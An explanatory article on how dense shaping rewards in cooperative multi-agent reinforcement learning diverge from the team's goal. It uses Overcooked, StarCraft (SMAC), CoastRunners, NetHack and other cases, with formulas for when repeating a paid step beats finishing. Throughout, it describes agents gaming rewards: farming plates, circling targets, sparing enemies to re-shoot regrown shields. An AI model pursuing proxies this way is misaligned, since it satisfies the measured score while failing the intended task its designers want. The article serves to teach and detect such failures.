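# Dense proxy rewards in cooperative multi-agent tasks: how they come apart from the team's goal, and how to detect it

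## The team task, its goal and the rewards that stand in for it

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several software agents learn by trial and error to do a job together, such as cooking a meal, winning a battle or surveying a stretch of ground. They learn from a reward, a number that the environment returns after each step. Their designers want them to finish the job, but early in training this often happens so rarely that the agents learn very little from a reward for finishing alone. Designers therefore usually add smaller, more frequent rewards for steps along the way. These added rewards are proxies, measurable quantities that the agents maximise in place of the intended goal. A team can sometimes collect them without finishing the job.

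A single agent in reinforcement learning observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The agent learns by trial and error. The learning algorithm adds up the rewards that follow its actions and adjusts the policy so that actions with better results than expected become more likely. The sum of rewards over one run of the task (an episode) is the return. Designers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 20 points fifty steps away counts for about 12 now.

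For teams, the usual formal model is the Markov game. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, give the cooperative version. There is a set of states and a number of agents, and at every time step each agent chooses one action from its own list. The choices together make up the joint action. The current state and the joint action determine how likely each possible next state is, and they also determine a single reward r, which every agent receives in full. A joint policy π consists of one policy per agent, and its quality is the expected discounted return:

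J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on to the end of the episode. E is the average over chance events and any randomness in the agents' choices. No agent has a private interest in this model, because anything that raises the return for one agent raises it for all of them.

Learning from r is hard because it is rarely nonzero. A sparse reward like this arrives only when the team reaches the intended goal, or a large part of it. The standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a player can take many actions in it without receiving any reward. If every episode returns zero, the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking one action above another. Even if the team succeeds after a few hundred moves, the algorithm still faces the credit assignment problem of determining which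 moves contributed to the success.

Both difficulties grow with the number of agents who must act together. In the rover task from *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), rovers roam a plane looking for points of interest, and a "coupling factor" sets how many of them must observe a point at the same time for the observation to count. The team learns its reward only at the end of the episode. If an untrained rover has a 1 in 100 chance of being near a given point at a given moment, and the rovers wander independently, the chance of success at that moment is 1 in 100 with a coupling factor of one, 1 in 10,000 with two, and 1 in a million with three. When the team does succeed, every rover gets the same reward, including any that were nowhere near the point.

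### Overcooked and its price list

Much of the research on learned teamwork uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, to study how trained agents cope with human partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) call it one of the most popular benchmarks for coordination. Two chefs move about a grid, and each has six actions: moving in one of four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the chef is facing. The chefs must put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a plate and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both chefs a reward of 20, and they try to make as many deliveries as they can before time runs out.

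The task takes nine interactions in the right order. A chef can hold only one object at a time, so three onions require three pick-ups and three placements. Fetching a plate, filling it and delivering it add three more. Between interactions, the chef has to walk around the kitchen with a partner in the way. Some versions add a tenth interaction. For example, *ToM2Vec* (2026) instructs its language-model agents to switch the pot on as well. Agents that press buttons at random will almost never complete the sequence.

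Urgun and Gungor trained teams in four kitchen layouts, first with only the 20 points per soup delivered and then with dense rewards written by a language model, which the researchers selected by how many points the trained teams earned from actual deliveries. In Coordination Ring, where the chefs have to circulate through a narrow loop, the team with the sparse reward averaged 0.15 valid deliveries per episode and the team with the best dense reward averaged 7.65. (The paper lists a return of 13 for the first team, which does not fit 0.15 deliveries at 20 points each, but either figure amounts to failure.) In Forced Coordination, where a wall of counters separates the chefs, the averages were 1.60 and 5.15. In Cramped Room, a single small shared space, the team with the sparse reward averaged 7.40 deliveries and the team with the best dense reward 9.40. Sparse rewards can therefore work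 even with limited training, but they fail in layouts where agents are unlikely to make a first delivery by chance, which are also the layouts where they most need to coordinate.

The standard remedy is a dense reward, which arrives often, for intermediate steps. When designers add such payments to a sparse reward in order to speed up learning, they speak of shaping rewards. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, use the values that come with JaxMARL, a widely used software library of multi-agent environments:

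| Event | Points | Times per soup | Points per soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing an ingredient in a pot | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Picking up a plate | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Picking up a finished soup | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Delivering the soup | 20 | 1 | 20 |

One three-ingredient soup therefore earns 17 points for the intermediate steps and 20 for delivery, so a team can earn almost half of the 37 points without delivering the soup.

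In general, the reward on which agent i trains has the form

training reward = r + λfᵢ

where r is the shared sparse reward, fᵢ is the shaping reward for that agent and λ is a weight that the designers choose. At λ = 1 the steps of one soup are worth the full 17 points, at λ = 0.5 they are worth 8.5, and at λ = 0 only deliveries count. The small i matters. The sparse reward is common property in a cooperative game, but nothing obliges designers to share out the shaping reward equally, and a chef may receive points only for the steps it performs itself.

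The learning algorithm raises the return that includes λfᵢ, while the designers judge the team by J(π), which does not. *CooT* (2025) notes that the dense rewards are absent once training is over, and agents that depend on them can then do markedly worse. For this reason, many designers shrink λ as training goes on. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents with copies of themselves, they reduced λ linearly to zero over the first 2.5 to 3.5 million time steps.

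Designers choose which steps to reward in Overcooked and by how much, so two papers that report training "with shaping" in the same kitchen may have trained their agents on quite different incentives. Carroll and colleagues rewarded picking up a plate only while a soup was cooking, whereas Kang and colleagues list the plate reward without any condition. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test of models that process both images and text, gives 2 points per step and 10 per delivery, so each delivered soup earns 10 points for the steps and 10 for the delivery. Its published scores add the two together, so a team could raise its score by preparing soups that it never delivers, and a reader would need a separate count to know how many were delivered. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) lists several alternative rewards for the same act, some of them penalties, so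 that picking up an onion may earn 5 points, earn nothing, or lose 5.

### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

The 17 points are a sensible measure of progress as long as nobody optimizes for them. When a competent team plays, putting onions in pots and picking up plates go along with delivering soups. This association may not hold once a learning algorithm is trained to increase the points themselves.

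Economists faced the same question in monetary policy. In "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in 1976, in the volumes from a conference held in Sydney in July 1975. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Both wordings are called Goodhart's law.

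In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) apply Goodhart's law to learning agents, treating the reward function as a proxy for the true objective. They expect optimising the proxy to improve the true objective at first, then harm it once the correlation between the two breaks down. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists this kind of breakdown, in which optimisation leads out of the range where the correlation held, as one of at least four mechanisms behind the law. The effect does not always occur. In the small single-agent problems that Karwowski and colleagues generated, the true objective rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. They paired true and proxy rewards at random, so this figure does not estimate how often a careful engineer's reward will fail, but it does show that the effect can occur without being deliberately constructed.

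Goodhart's law is about the relation between a proxy and a goal. Behaviour that exploits a gap between the two is usually called specification gaming, or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Karwowski and colleagues treat the pattern predicted by Goodhart's law as one kind of specification gaming, in which pursuing the proxy helps for a while before it hurts. The Lego arm may not fit that pattern, since pursuing the proxy may never have helped it stack the blocks.

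Some specification gaming comes from the reward and some from errors in the simulator, and the source affects what designers can do about it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat in the racing game Coast Runners that earned a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to circle through the same blocks repeatedly and did not complete the course. The game worked as intended, so the fault was in the reward. They also describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's physics allowed it. A useful test is whether the behaviour would still earn reward in a simulator without errors. The boat's circling would, whereas the robot would have to learn to walk.

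Dense team rewards raise the same kind of problem as the boat. A chef who repeatedly picks up a plate and puts it back on the counter is following the environment's rules, so if each pick-up earns 3 points, the fault lies in the reward. The same is true of StarCraft agents that repeatedly collect damage points from enemy shields that regenerate. Fixing software bugs doesn't help in such cases, but changing the rewards may. Krakovna and colleagues note that one family of shaping rewards, which is based on changes in a score assigned to each state, leaves the best policy unchanged.

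### Tasks for one and tasks for two

The intended goal so far has been delivered soups, but designers often also want the agents to work together, and a delivered soup doesn't always show that they did. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from earlier research on planning between tasks with required cooperation, where the team cannot reach the goal unless every member takes part, and tasks with non-required cooperation, where one member could do everything alone.

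Overcooked has layouts that require cooperation and layouts where it is optional. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can serve a dish alone because the things needed for a soup are on different sides of the dividing counters, so the chefs have to pass them across. In Cramped Room, either chef can perform every step. Cooperation is also optional in Counter Circuit, a kitchen laid out as a loop around a long central counter. Passing onions over the counter is more efficient, but a chef can ignore the partner and carry each onion around the loop. In the rover task, cooperation is optional when the coupling factor is one and required when it is higher.

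Biswas and colleagues tested whether a team's score shows which kind of play it has adopted. They counted "constructive interdependencies", in which one player's action sets up a condition that the other's later action needs, as when one leaves an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The object must end up in a finished dish, so passing it back and forth doesn't count. When trained agents played with humans, the correlation between this count and the task reward was 0.81 in Forced Coordination, where no soup can be made without hand-overs, but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. The score in Counter Circuit was therefore a poor guide to how much the players relied on each other. When agents played Counter Circuit with copies of themselves, two pairs trained by different methods each scored 120 points, but one averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the other 1.82.

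A team's coordination goal is the part of the intended goal that concerns how the agents' actions fit together. When the task requires cooperation, the sparse reward captures this goal, because the agents can only make a delivery by working together. When cooperation is optional, even the sparse reward is only a proxy for coordination, and designers who want teamwork have to measure it separately. For example, Carroll and colleagues found that in most layouts, an agent trained from the start with a competent model of a human player never became good at the game and let its partner earn the reward for both. This did not happen in Forced Coordination, because a passive agent there earned nothing.

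The step rewards do not close this gap. Each one in the table above is for an act that a single chef performs, and none is for leaving an onion within the partner's reach, although every soup in Forced Coordination depends on it. A dense reward can instead depend on what the agents do together. Kang and colleagues also train agents on a task in which four agents must spread out over four destinations, and the reward is 1, 2, 5 or 10 points depending on how many different destinations the team covers. Two agents at the same destination count once, so an agent adds to the reward only by going where its partners are not.

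## Why repeating a paid step can beat finishing the task

A reward of 3 points can be worth more than a reward of 20 if the agent can collect the 3 points repeatedly. Reward farming means repeating a step to collect its reward, without making progress towards the goal. Whether farming has a higher return than finishing the task depends on how large the step's reward is, how quickly the agent can repeat the step, how far away the goal is, and what happens once the agent gets there.

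### The value of a loop

Suppose an agent can earn c points now and another c points every k steps, without limit. Each payment counts for less than the one before it, by a factor of γ^k. After the first payment, the agent has the same loop ahead of it, only k steps later. If L is the value of the loop, then L = c + γ^k·L, and solving for L gives

L = c + cγ^k + cγ^(2k) + … = c / (1 − γ^k)

The agent could instead walk to a goal that pays G points once, at step T, after which the episode ends. That is worth γ^T·G at the start. Farming therefore has the higher return whenever

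c / (1 − γ^k) > γ^T·G

Suppose agents can repeat a step every four time steps for a reward of 3 points each time, starting immediately, or reach a goal twenty time steps away for 20 points. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, repeating the step forever is worth 3/0.0394, or about 76 points, and the goal is worth about 16. The loop overtakes the goal's value with its seventh reward, at step 24. To make the goal the better choice, the designers would have to raise its reward from 20 points to more than 93.

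Four steps later the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so the policy with the highest return never goes to the goal. A time limit does not remove the incentive to farm. In an episode of 200 steps, an agent that can tell how much time is left gets the highest return by farming for 180 steps and then walking to the goal in the last 20. Designers who checked only whether the agent reached the goal would not notice the farming.

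Changing the discount factor does not help in this example. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 8.7 points and the goal 2.4, and at γ = 0.999 the loop is worth about 751 and the goal just under 20. With these distances, no value of γ makes the goal worth more than the loop unless the reward for the step is below about 1.34 points.

Designers sometimes give the agent a small penalty for every step to discourage wasted time. This works only if the penalty is large enough that a full loop loses points. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a talk on an earlier paper of the same name, gives an example without discounting. A bicycle loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point, and enough round trips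 will earn more than any goal reward. The penalty per move would have to exceed 1.5 points for a round trip to lose points.

All of this assumes that the goal ends the episode. If the agent can reach the goal repeatedly, the goal is a loop too, and the fair comparison is between rewards per step. In the example with 3 and 20 points, farming yields 3/4 = 0.75 points per step, while reaching the goal every twenty steps would yield 20/20 = 1 point per step. The goal's discounted value would rise from 16 to about 90, which is more than the 76 points from farming. Letting the episode continue after the goal therefore changes which policy is better, even though the rewards, distances and discount factor stay the same.

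### A constructed kitchen

Overcooked is repeatable in this way, since the chefs go on cooking after each delivery. Whether repeatedly collecting an intermediate reward can beat making and delivering soup depends on how many points each earns per step.

This kitchen is a made-up example. It uses the same rewards as Kang and colleagues, which total 37 points per delivered soup, but changes the rules for plates. A chef may return a clean plate to the stack, and every pick-up earns 3 points, even when no soup needs a plate. Both chefs train on the team's total reward, with each reward counted once.

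A skilled team in this kitchen delivers nine soups in 200 steps, or one about every 22 steps. Each soup cooks for 20 steps, so a team with only one pot would have about two steps to empty and refill it between soups. The kitchen therefore needs at least two pots. Nine soups are worth 9 × 37 = 333 points, or about 1.67 per step.

The total reward from plates depends on how many steps one round takes. A round takes four steps if the return shelf is next to the stack: the chef turns to the shelf, puts the plate down, turns to the stack and takes another plate. It takes three if the chef can put the plate straight back on the stack but must wait one step before taking another, and two if there is no wait.

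| What the two chefs do | Team points per step | Team points in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver nine soups | 1.67 | 333 |
| Farm plates, four-step loop | 1.50 | 300 |
| Farm plates, three-step loop | 2.00 | 400 |
| Farm plates, two-step loop | 3.00 | 600 |

With the four-step loop, the skilled team earns slightly more from making soup than from repeating the plate step. A team that delivers eight soups earns 296 points and would earn slightly more from plates. With the three-step loop, a team has to deliver eleven soups to earn more by cooking, which is more than even the skilled team delivers.

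The result also depends on how the designers divide the rewards between the chefs. If each chef trains on the full 20 points for every delivery but only on the intermediate rewards it earns itself, nine soups bring each chef an average of 1.28 points per step. That again beats the three-step loop, which earns a chef 1.00 per step, but farming the two-step loop still earns more, at 1.50.

Published versions of Overcooked have rules that make this kind of farming harder. Gessler and colleagues, like Carroll and colleagues before them, reward picking up a plate only while a dish is cooking, and they reward a step only if it fits the current recipe. In the constructed kitchen with one pot in use, rewarding plates only during cooking would limit each chef to five four-step loops in the 20 steps each soup takes to cook. The team could still earn 30 points from plates in that time, but it would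 have to fill the pot first and empty it before starting again. The chefs would otherwise spend part of those 20 steps waiting, so the remaining farming might prevent few deliveries.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* uses a different rule. One condition for a "useful" plate pick-up is that no plates are on the counter, so a chef who puts a plate down there gets no reward for picking it up again.

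### Why farming has an advantage early in training

The figure of nine soups in 200 steps is for a team that already knows how to cook. A team that delivers one soup in 200 steps earns 37 points, or 0.185 per step. Two chefs who each pick up a plate once every 32 steps earn slightly more than that. Early in training, then, chefs can farm more reward than a one-soup team earns by wandering around the kitchen and occasionally putting a plate back so they can pick it up again.

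The formula for a single goal also shows this. If the agent's attempt succeeds with probability p, the goal is worth p·γ^T·G. In the example above, an agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can expect only 0.16 points from attempting the goal. Even without repetition, a single reward of 3 points is worth about eighteen times as much.

Credit assignment favours plates as well, because their 3 points arrive at once and every time.

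Once the chefs have started farming plates, they may find it hard to stop. A learning algorithm usually estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will then follow its current policy. For a chef who farms plates, the estimated value of putting an onion in the pot is therefore that of one onion followed by a return to the plates. The onion earns 3 points but seldom leads to a soup, because nobody adds the other onions or serves the soup. As the chefs spend more time on plates, they also make fewer deliveries for the algorithm to learn from. A team could therefore settle on the four-step loop, even though it would earn more by cooking well.

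A reward for an early step can still work as intended. If the chefs cannot take an onion back out of a pot, they can keep collecting the reward for placing onions only by filling more pots. A full pot becomes free again only when someone removes the soup, so chefs who follow this reward end up a few actions away from a delivery.

### Steps that the agent can undo

The formula indicates which features make a step worth farming. The agent may be able to undo the step and repeat it, as with the plate. The object that gives the reward may reappear after the agent collects it, or the quantity that the reward measures may grow back. Reaching the goal may also end the rewards, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the goal. The best-known cases of reward farming, most of which involve a single agent, have at least one of these features, and several have more than one.

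A simulated bicycle is the standard example of a rewarded step that the agent can undo. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but, in a passage that Klassen quotes, "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the roughly half of each circle that took it towards the goal, and received no penalty on the other half.

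Retellings have altered the case a little. *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, an online collection, describes "tiny circles", and *Specification Gaming Examples*, a longer catalogue, describes the bicycle as circling the goal. The original detail is more useful because circles of that size around the starting point suggest that the agent had learned to balance and steer. That was much of the skill the designers wanted, but the rewards gave the agent no reason to use it to reach the goal.

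The soccer robot is a similar case, but it is less well documented. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded the robot for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. According to *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, it learned to stay next to the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as possible. That collection cites a personal communication from Andre and Teller to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, while *Specification Gaming Examples* cites a paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell. Neither collection gives a score or a training time, so the case is best treated as an anecdote about how such a reward can fail. The robot can touch the ball again as soon as it has moved away from it, so k in the formula is as small as the robot's motors allow.

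In both cases the designers rewarded a change in one direction and set no penalty for the change back. An agent cannot gain from repeating a loop if each shaping reward is the change in a score attached to each state. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that do not have this form.

### Targets that reappear and quantities that regrow

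In CoastRunners, the boat-racing game from the last section, the targets reappeared by themselves, so the agent could hit them again without undoing anything. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark because they assumed the score would reflect how well the boat raced. The boat found an isolated lagoon with three targets and learned to turn in a wide circle, reaching the targets just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

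OpenAI also reports that the boat scored higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. Under that scoring system, circling in the lagoon was therefore a better policy than finishing the race, even for an agent that could drive perfectly. The comparison with human players alone could mislead, because they try to win the race and so give up points.

*Specification Gaming Examples* lists other loops of this kind. In the Atari game Elevator Action, an agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over for a small reward each time. In Qbert, an agent lured an opponent into following it off a cliff. The agent lost a life but earned enough points for an extra one, so losing lives didn't limit how often it could repeat the trick.

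The reward can also depend on a quantity that grows back, like the enemy shields in StarCraft from the last section. The quantity doesn't have to be physical. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, describes an agent that Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red. Badges and other large rewards are very far apart in that game, so Whidden also rewarded the agent for reaching screens that didn't closely match any it had already seen. This helped the agent leave the first room, but it then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passing characters kept producing screens that counted as new.

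In Pokémon Red, animations kept renewing the agent's novelty reward, which should otherwise have run out in each place once the agent had seen it. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as a new screen, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

### When finishing ends the payments

When reaching the goal ends the episode, an agent can earn more by repeating a loop with even a modest reward. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi et al., 2020) includes a small test problem that shows how large this effect can be. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and earns 1 point for reaching the bottom right corner. The episode ends when it gets there or after 10,000 steps. The advice the researchers wanted to give the agent was worth 1 point for every move right or down.

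The advice is good, because every shortest path consists entirely of moves right and down. Behboudian and colleagues tested ways to convert it into a safer form. If a designer simply added the points to the reward instead, an agent that followed the advice perfectly would earn 39 points, 38 for the moves on the shortest path and 1 for reaching the goal. An agent that moved right and then left for the whole episode would earn 5,000 points without discounting and never reach the goal.

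An episode may also end because the agent fails, so farming can be a way to avoid risk. NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game, is an example, though the evidence is more mixed than the usual description suggests. The player has to get through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface, which players call ascension. A winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps, and death is permanent. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) turned the game into a training environment, and one of its tasks rewards the agent for each increase in the game's score. Early in the game, that score comes mainly from killing monsters and going down to new levels.

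*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition with 631 entries. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions (wins), then by median score. No agent came close to ascending, so median score decided the result. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents "learned to 'camp'" on the early levels and kill monsters repeatedly, which they treat as an instance of Goodhart's law.

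The competition report supports part of this description. Hambro and colleagues found agents that stayed on the top levels, but they call the restriction intentional and attribute it to the ranking. The characters varied widely in strength, and a team could raise its median score by helping the weaker ones, which survived longer where the monsters were less dangerous. The three best entries were handwritten programs that used no learning. The winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then went down quickly, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024). Human programmers therefore chose some of the camping in response to the score, and AutoAscend camped at least partly to prepare for going deeper.

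The formula helps to explain why staying near the surface was worthwhile. A risk of death at each step works like extra discounting, because a dead character earns nothing more. With γ at 0.99, a stream of 1 point per step is worth 100 points if there is no danger, but only about 50 if the character has a 1% chance of dying at each step. A deeper level with that much danger would have to yield roughly twice as many points per step for an agent to gain by going there. But characters who camped instead of exploring could run out of food, which Hambro and colleagues think contributed to the large number of deaths from starvation.

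In CoastRunners, the loop was better than finishing for any driver, however skilled, but the NetHack score generally rewards winning. In a sample of 20,000 games in which human players ascended, the average score was 6.98 million, while the winning entry in the competition had a median of 5,300. A perfect player who wanted points would have had good reason to go deep into the dungeon. But the agents had almost no chance of ascending, so the reward for it could hardly influence how they played. Repeating a rewarded step in NetHack was better only for players who, like these agents, were too weak to win.

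### The same reward in a different environment

None of these rewards is obviously wrong when written down. Rewarding a boat for hitting targets along a course encourages it to follow the course, provided that each target gives a reward only once. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the targets reappear, the same reward can lead the boat to keep hitting them instead of finishing. They doubt that the boat in CoastRunners would have learned to circle forever if the game's designers had placed the targets a little differently or left out the lagoon.

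Whether an agent gets stuck in a loop also depends on what it can observe. The Pokémon agent got stuck because it was rewarded for novelty, the town contained animations, and the agent saw the screen as raw pixels. Dharna and colleagues note that an agent that registered only the presence of flowers, and not their exact shape and colour, would not have fallen into this loop, though it might have found another. Whidden only needed to raise the threshold, but he had to know what moved on the screen to know that it was too low.

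For this reason, a designer cannot judge a reward from its point values alone. In every version of the constructed kitchen, a plate earns 3 points and a soup earns 37. The skilled team earns more by cooking when returning and replacing a plate takes four steps, but more by farming plates when it takes three.

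## How a reward that helps at first turns against the goal later in training

Chefs farm plates because they cannot yet cook. A dense reward can also fail much later, after it has helped agents learn the task. By then the team succeeds almost every time, but with further training it learns to collect more reward by succeeding less often.

The best-documented case in a team comes from SMAC, a set of 14 small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). Each soldier in one army is controlled by its own learning agent, which observes only the ground near that soldier. The game's own scripts control the other army. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The stated goal is the highest possible win rate.

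### The reward in StarCraft

SMAC's default reward is dense. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as a sum of three parts:

reward for one time step = damage dealt to enemies + 10 for each enemy killed + 200 for winning the battle

Damage includes both health and shields, and all agents receive the same reward. SMAC divides this reward by the total of all enemy health, shields and bonuses on the map, then multiplies it by 20, according to the paper on *SMAClite*, a lightweight copy of SMAC (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023). A perfect battle should therefore return 20 on every map.

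SMAC also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) describes learning from this reward as "prohibitively hard" in most of the battles. Samvelyan's team encouraged researchers to keep the default reward so that their results would be comparable, so any flaw in it would affect experiments in many laboratories.

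Agents also exploited the sparse reward. Jakob Foerster, one of SMAC's creators, told Dharna and colleagues about early teams trained without shaping rewards. Their rewards rose as expected, but the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their soldiers, and StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. Unlike the fault in the dense reward, this one was in the simulator, and SMAC's designers fixed it by changing what happens at the area's boundary.

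### Enemies worth keeping alive

Soldiers of the Protoss race in StarCraft have a shield as well as health. An attacker has to remove the shield before it can reduce the health, and the shield grows back if nobody hits the soldier for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan, in an account he wrote for Dharna and colleagues, says his agents learned to exploit this by sparing enemies they could have killed, waiting for their shields to recover, and repeatedly shooting the shields down again.

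Samvelyan does not give a map, win rate or training time, but Zawalski and colleagues give all three for what appears to be the same behaviour. They were testing a new learning algorithm, MA-Trace, on all 14 maps, including 3s_vs_5z. On this map, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight hand to hand and beat Stalkers at close range. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the only way to win is "kiting", in which the Stalkers run from the Zealots, turn to shoot while there is still a gap, and run again. This takes at least 100 time steps. Shields have some time to recover whenever the Stalkers are running, so agents that play as intended are likely to come across the extra reward.

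After a short period of training, the MA-Trace team won almost every battle. Later, its average return rose quickly while its win rate fell and became unstable. By the end of training, the median and both quartiles of the win rate over ten runs were 0%. On each of the other 13 maps, the same algorithm finished with a median win rate of at least 78%. Zawalski and colleagues conclude that the team had learned to earn more reward by keeping its opponents alive than by killing them.

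In the same comparison, MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX finished with median win rates of 98% to 100% on 3s_vs_5z. COMA finished at 0%, like MA-Trace, but it did badly even on SMAC's easy maps. The final win rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a team never learned to win or learned and then stopped. MA-Trace trained for up to three days, usually about 300 million time steps, and it is unclear whether the other algorithms would have made the same discovery with that much training. Michalski and colleagues trained teams on the SMAClite version of this map for only 4 million steps, and the team they examined kited the Zealots as intended.

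Dharna and colleagues mention that SMAC's developers patched the shield exploit but don't say when. Zawalski's team still ran into it two years after the benchmark came out, so the patch either came later or fixed only part of the problem.

### What a regrown shield is worth

A Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. On 3s_vs_5z the designed maximum is therefore made up as follows:

| Source of reward | Raw points | Points after scaling |
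|---|---|---|
| Removing the health of five Zealots | 500 | 10 |
| Removing their shields once | 250 | 5 |
| Killing all five | 50 | 1 |
| Winning | 200 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 |

After scaling, destroying one regrown shield, worth 50 raw points, earns 1 point, and destroying four earns as much as the win bonus. If all five Zealots regrow their shields once, the team can earn 5 extra points, as much as all the kill and win bonuses combined.

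A return above 20 means that enemies recovered health or shields during the battle, because the reward has no other source of extra points. This can happen without farming. Michalski and colleagues report an average return of 20.25 for a team that held a line against a crowd of Zerglings, which slowly regain health by themselves. A team can also farm and still have a return below 20. If it kills four Zealots and leaves the fifth barely alive, it has earned almost 15.8 points, and it can then farm a little over four regrown shields before its return reaches 20, all without winning.

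SMAClite reports a second example of farming, with a healer instead of shields. On a map where the enemy army includes a Medivac, which heals other soldiers, the agents killed the Medivac last and stopped shooting at wounded enemies so that it could heal them. Their average return was 24.63, above the designed maximum of 20, so at least 4.63 points came from damage to health that enemies had regained. SMAClite gives no win rate for these agents, and since they did eventually kill the Medivac, the farming may have lost them few battles. A return above the designed maximum can therefore accompany anything from a harmless delay to a collapse in the win rate.

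Shield regrowth in SMAC may be worth even more than the table suggests. *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on another multi-agent learning method, explains that the default reward is the absolute value of the change in enemy points, plus any bonus for kills. A step in which enemies regain 10 shield points and lose nothing therefore earns the same as a step in which they lose 10. A regrown shield could earn the team up to 2 points, one while it grows and one when the Stalkers destroy it, so two regrown shields could match the win bonus.

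Michalski and colleagues instead think that SMAC subtracts points when enemies heal, which would explain why teams on the Medivac map score lower in SMAC than in SMAClite. But under that rule, a team would lose 50 raw points while a shield grew back and regain them by destroying it. The cycle would earn nothing, so the MA-Trace team would have had no reason to change its behaviour. The absolute value therefore explains the shield case better. Both accounts can still be right about what happens on their own maps. In heavy fighting, healing during a step cancels part of the damage and lowers the reward. If the Stalkers hold their fire, there is no damage to cancel, and the absolute value turns the regrowth into a reward.

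The rule that Michalski's team describes would have been safer. *UneVEn* reports that a signed version, in which regrowth counts as a loss, made little difference to the performance of two standard algorithms on most maps and improved it on some.

### Why a farming team starts to lose

A team could spend most of the battle repeatedly damaging enemy shields as they regenerate and then win, earning both the damage reward and the reward for winning. Zawalski and colleagues did not break down the lost battles by cause, but the rules of SMAC may explain why this plan often fails.

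Suppose one Zealot is left and the next shot will kill it. Killing it now earns 4.2 points, 4 for the win and 0.2 for the kill. Waiting for its shield to grow back lets the team earn 1 extra point. Without discounting, waiting raises the team's expected return if it lowers the chance of winning by less than 1/4.2, or about 24 percentage points. If the regrowth itself also earns a point, the threshold doubles to about 48 percentage points. So even a policy that maximises the return will give up many wins.

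Discounting makes waiting less attractive, since at MA-Trace's discount factor of 0.99, postponing a win by 50 steps cuts its 4 points to about 2.4. If a round of farming takes 50 steps and only the damage earns points, the team has to destroy about three regrown shields per round to make up for the delay. If regrowth earns points too, two shields are enough. The team therefore does best by keeping several Zealots alive at once. This is more dangerous than keeping one alive, but the default reward has no penalty for losing soldiers. Michalski and colleagues noticed that their Stalkers became "lazy" about kiting once few Zealots remained, and they think the missing penalty is the likely cause.

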